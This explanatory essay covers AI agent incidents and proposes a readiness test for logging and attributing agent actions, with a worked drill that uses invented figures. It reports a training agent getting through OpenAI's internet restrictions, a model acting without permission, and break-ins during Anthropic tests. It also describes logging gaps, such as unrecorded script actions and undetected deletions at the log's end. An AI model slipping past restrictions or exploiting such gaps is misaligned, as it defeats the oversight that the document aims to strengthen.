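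In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, which counts against those safeguards. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. About a week later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The cancellation suggests that OpenAI takes its conditions seriously, since it shows that a failed test can change the company's plans.

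Outsiders know less about Anthropic's incidents than about OpenAI's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported in early September that METR's review of OpenAI's incident was already public, while its review of Anthropic's was still being planned. Anthropic later conceded in an assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

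Anthropic told US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three break-ins. In a letter on September 2, Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, but according to Casar it hadn't fully explained which models, test types and dates they covered. Without those details, nobody can calculate a useful rate from the three incidents.

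Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the logs, which could contain attack methods or the victims' data. It could still give them to a reviewer under an agreement, and could immediately give an outsider a checkpoint of the logs so a later reviewer could confirm they hadn't changed.

### A readiness test

An ordinary company that wants to give its agents more freedom gets no pass mark from any of these texts. The test below is a synthesis of the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has validated it in this form. It has four measures:

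1. The share of actions recorded. Testers have agents carry out a known list of actions, then count how many appear in the log.
2. The share traced to a run and an owner. Analysts try to trace each action on the list, and those missing from the log count as failures.
3. The share of altered records detected. Testers edit and delete records in a copy of the log, including records at the end.
4. Time to attribution in an unannounced drill. The clock starts with the action and stops when the SOC identifies the responsible party correctly.

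The testers need their own list of the actions, because if a company used its log to count them, a log that missed half would still score 100%.

The company should set its pass marks before it sees the results, and they should be higher for an agent that can delete customer data than for one that reads public web pages. It should also report sensitive actions separately, because a log can capture nearly everything an agent does and still miss the few actions an investigator will ask about.

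### One drill with numbers

Suppose a company wants to let its coding agents install software without approval. In this example, which uses invented figures, its testers have the agents perform 1,000 actions, including 50 sensitive ones such as opening a credential store that holds fake passwords. The testers also make 25 changes to a copy of the log.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All actions recorded | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
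| Sensitive actions recorded | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Actions traced to the right run and owner | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Altered records detected | 20 of 25 | 80% |

The overall figure of 96% is high, but half of the 40 missing actions were sensitive. Scripts started by the agent had performed them, and the harness did not record them. Another 60 actions were in the log but could not be traced to a specific agent, because two agents shared a key. The five undetected alterations were all deletions from the end of the log, after the last outside checkpoint, so protecting the end would raise the score much more than stronger signatures would.

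For the fourth measure, a tester copies the key of an agent that writes sales reports and uses it from another laptop at 02:00 on a Saturday. Only one senior manager knows about the drill.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The tester logs in to a database with the copied key and exports fake records |
| 02:06 | An alert reaches the analyst on duty |
| 02:15 | She withdraws the key |
| 02:24 | She finds the key in the registry and blames the sales agent |
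| 02:50 | The agent's owner answers the phone and says it wasn't due to run |
| 03:12 | She finds no matching run, traces the connection to the tester's laptop and reports a stolen key |

The time to attribution is 72 minutes. A company that measured only to the first answer, which was wrong, would report 24 minutes. The analyst rightly contained the activity 57 minutes before she understood it. At five actions a minute, an agent with that key could have taken 75 actions before she withdrew it, compared with 360 if she had waited for a correct attribution.

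Given these results, the company shouldn't yet let its agents install software unsupervised. It could use the operating system to record what scripts do, give each agent its own key, and send the log's length to an outsider more often. Then it should repeat the test with new actions, since its staff now know the old ones.

One drill can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Even after eight correct attributions in eight drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. More drills narrow that range, but each takes analysts' time away from real alerts.

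The four measures also don't cover whether the agent should have acted at all. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. The readiness test covers only traceability. Surapani and colleagues also consider limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions an unsolved problem, so a company could pass the test with an agent that slowly copies an entire database.

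### The case against strict conditions

Strict conditions are expensive and slow work down. The monitoring that Help Net Security describes adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and OpenAI said its tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. In August, a significant number of workloads, including safety research, were still waiting for upgraded environments. OpenAI gave priority to the safety research. At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy work, most of them before the break-ins became known.

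Those costs are a poor guide for most companies. OpenAI's system inspects the model's internal activity at every token, whereas the recorders in the experiments added only milliseconds per action. Testing takes little staff time. Two testers spending three eight-hour days on each quarterly test would work 192 hours a year in total.

Delay is a stronger objection for a company whose competitors don't wait. Companies that ignore voluntary conditions gain an advantage over those that follow them, and a developer under pressure can weaken its own. Common rules would reduce that problem, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. However, companies that write their own standards have a reason to choose ones they already meet. Governments could set the minimum instead, though legal duties can also be delayed, as the EU's postponement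 shows.

Logging also reduces privacy, but the readiness test measures links between actions, runs and owners, so a company can pass it while encrypting the prompts and deleting them earlier.

The most serious objection to these conditions is that companies can meet them by producing documents that prove little. A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence, and Anthropic's own pre-release audits missed the behaviour that mattered. A company can also meet the wording of Article 12 with a log that its agent can rewrite. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases but doubts that they would be enough even if fully implemented.

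This is a good reason to prefer conditions that a company can visibly fail. A policy's claim that all agent actions are logged is hard to disprove by reading the policy, but a tester with a list of 1,000 actions can do it in an afternoon. Companies could still rehearse for the test or choose easy actions, so someone outside the team seeking more autonomy for its agents should write the list.
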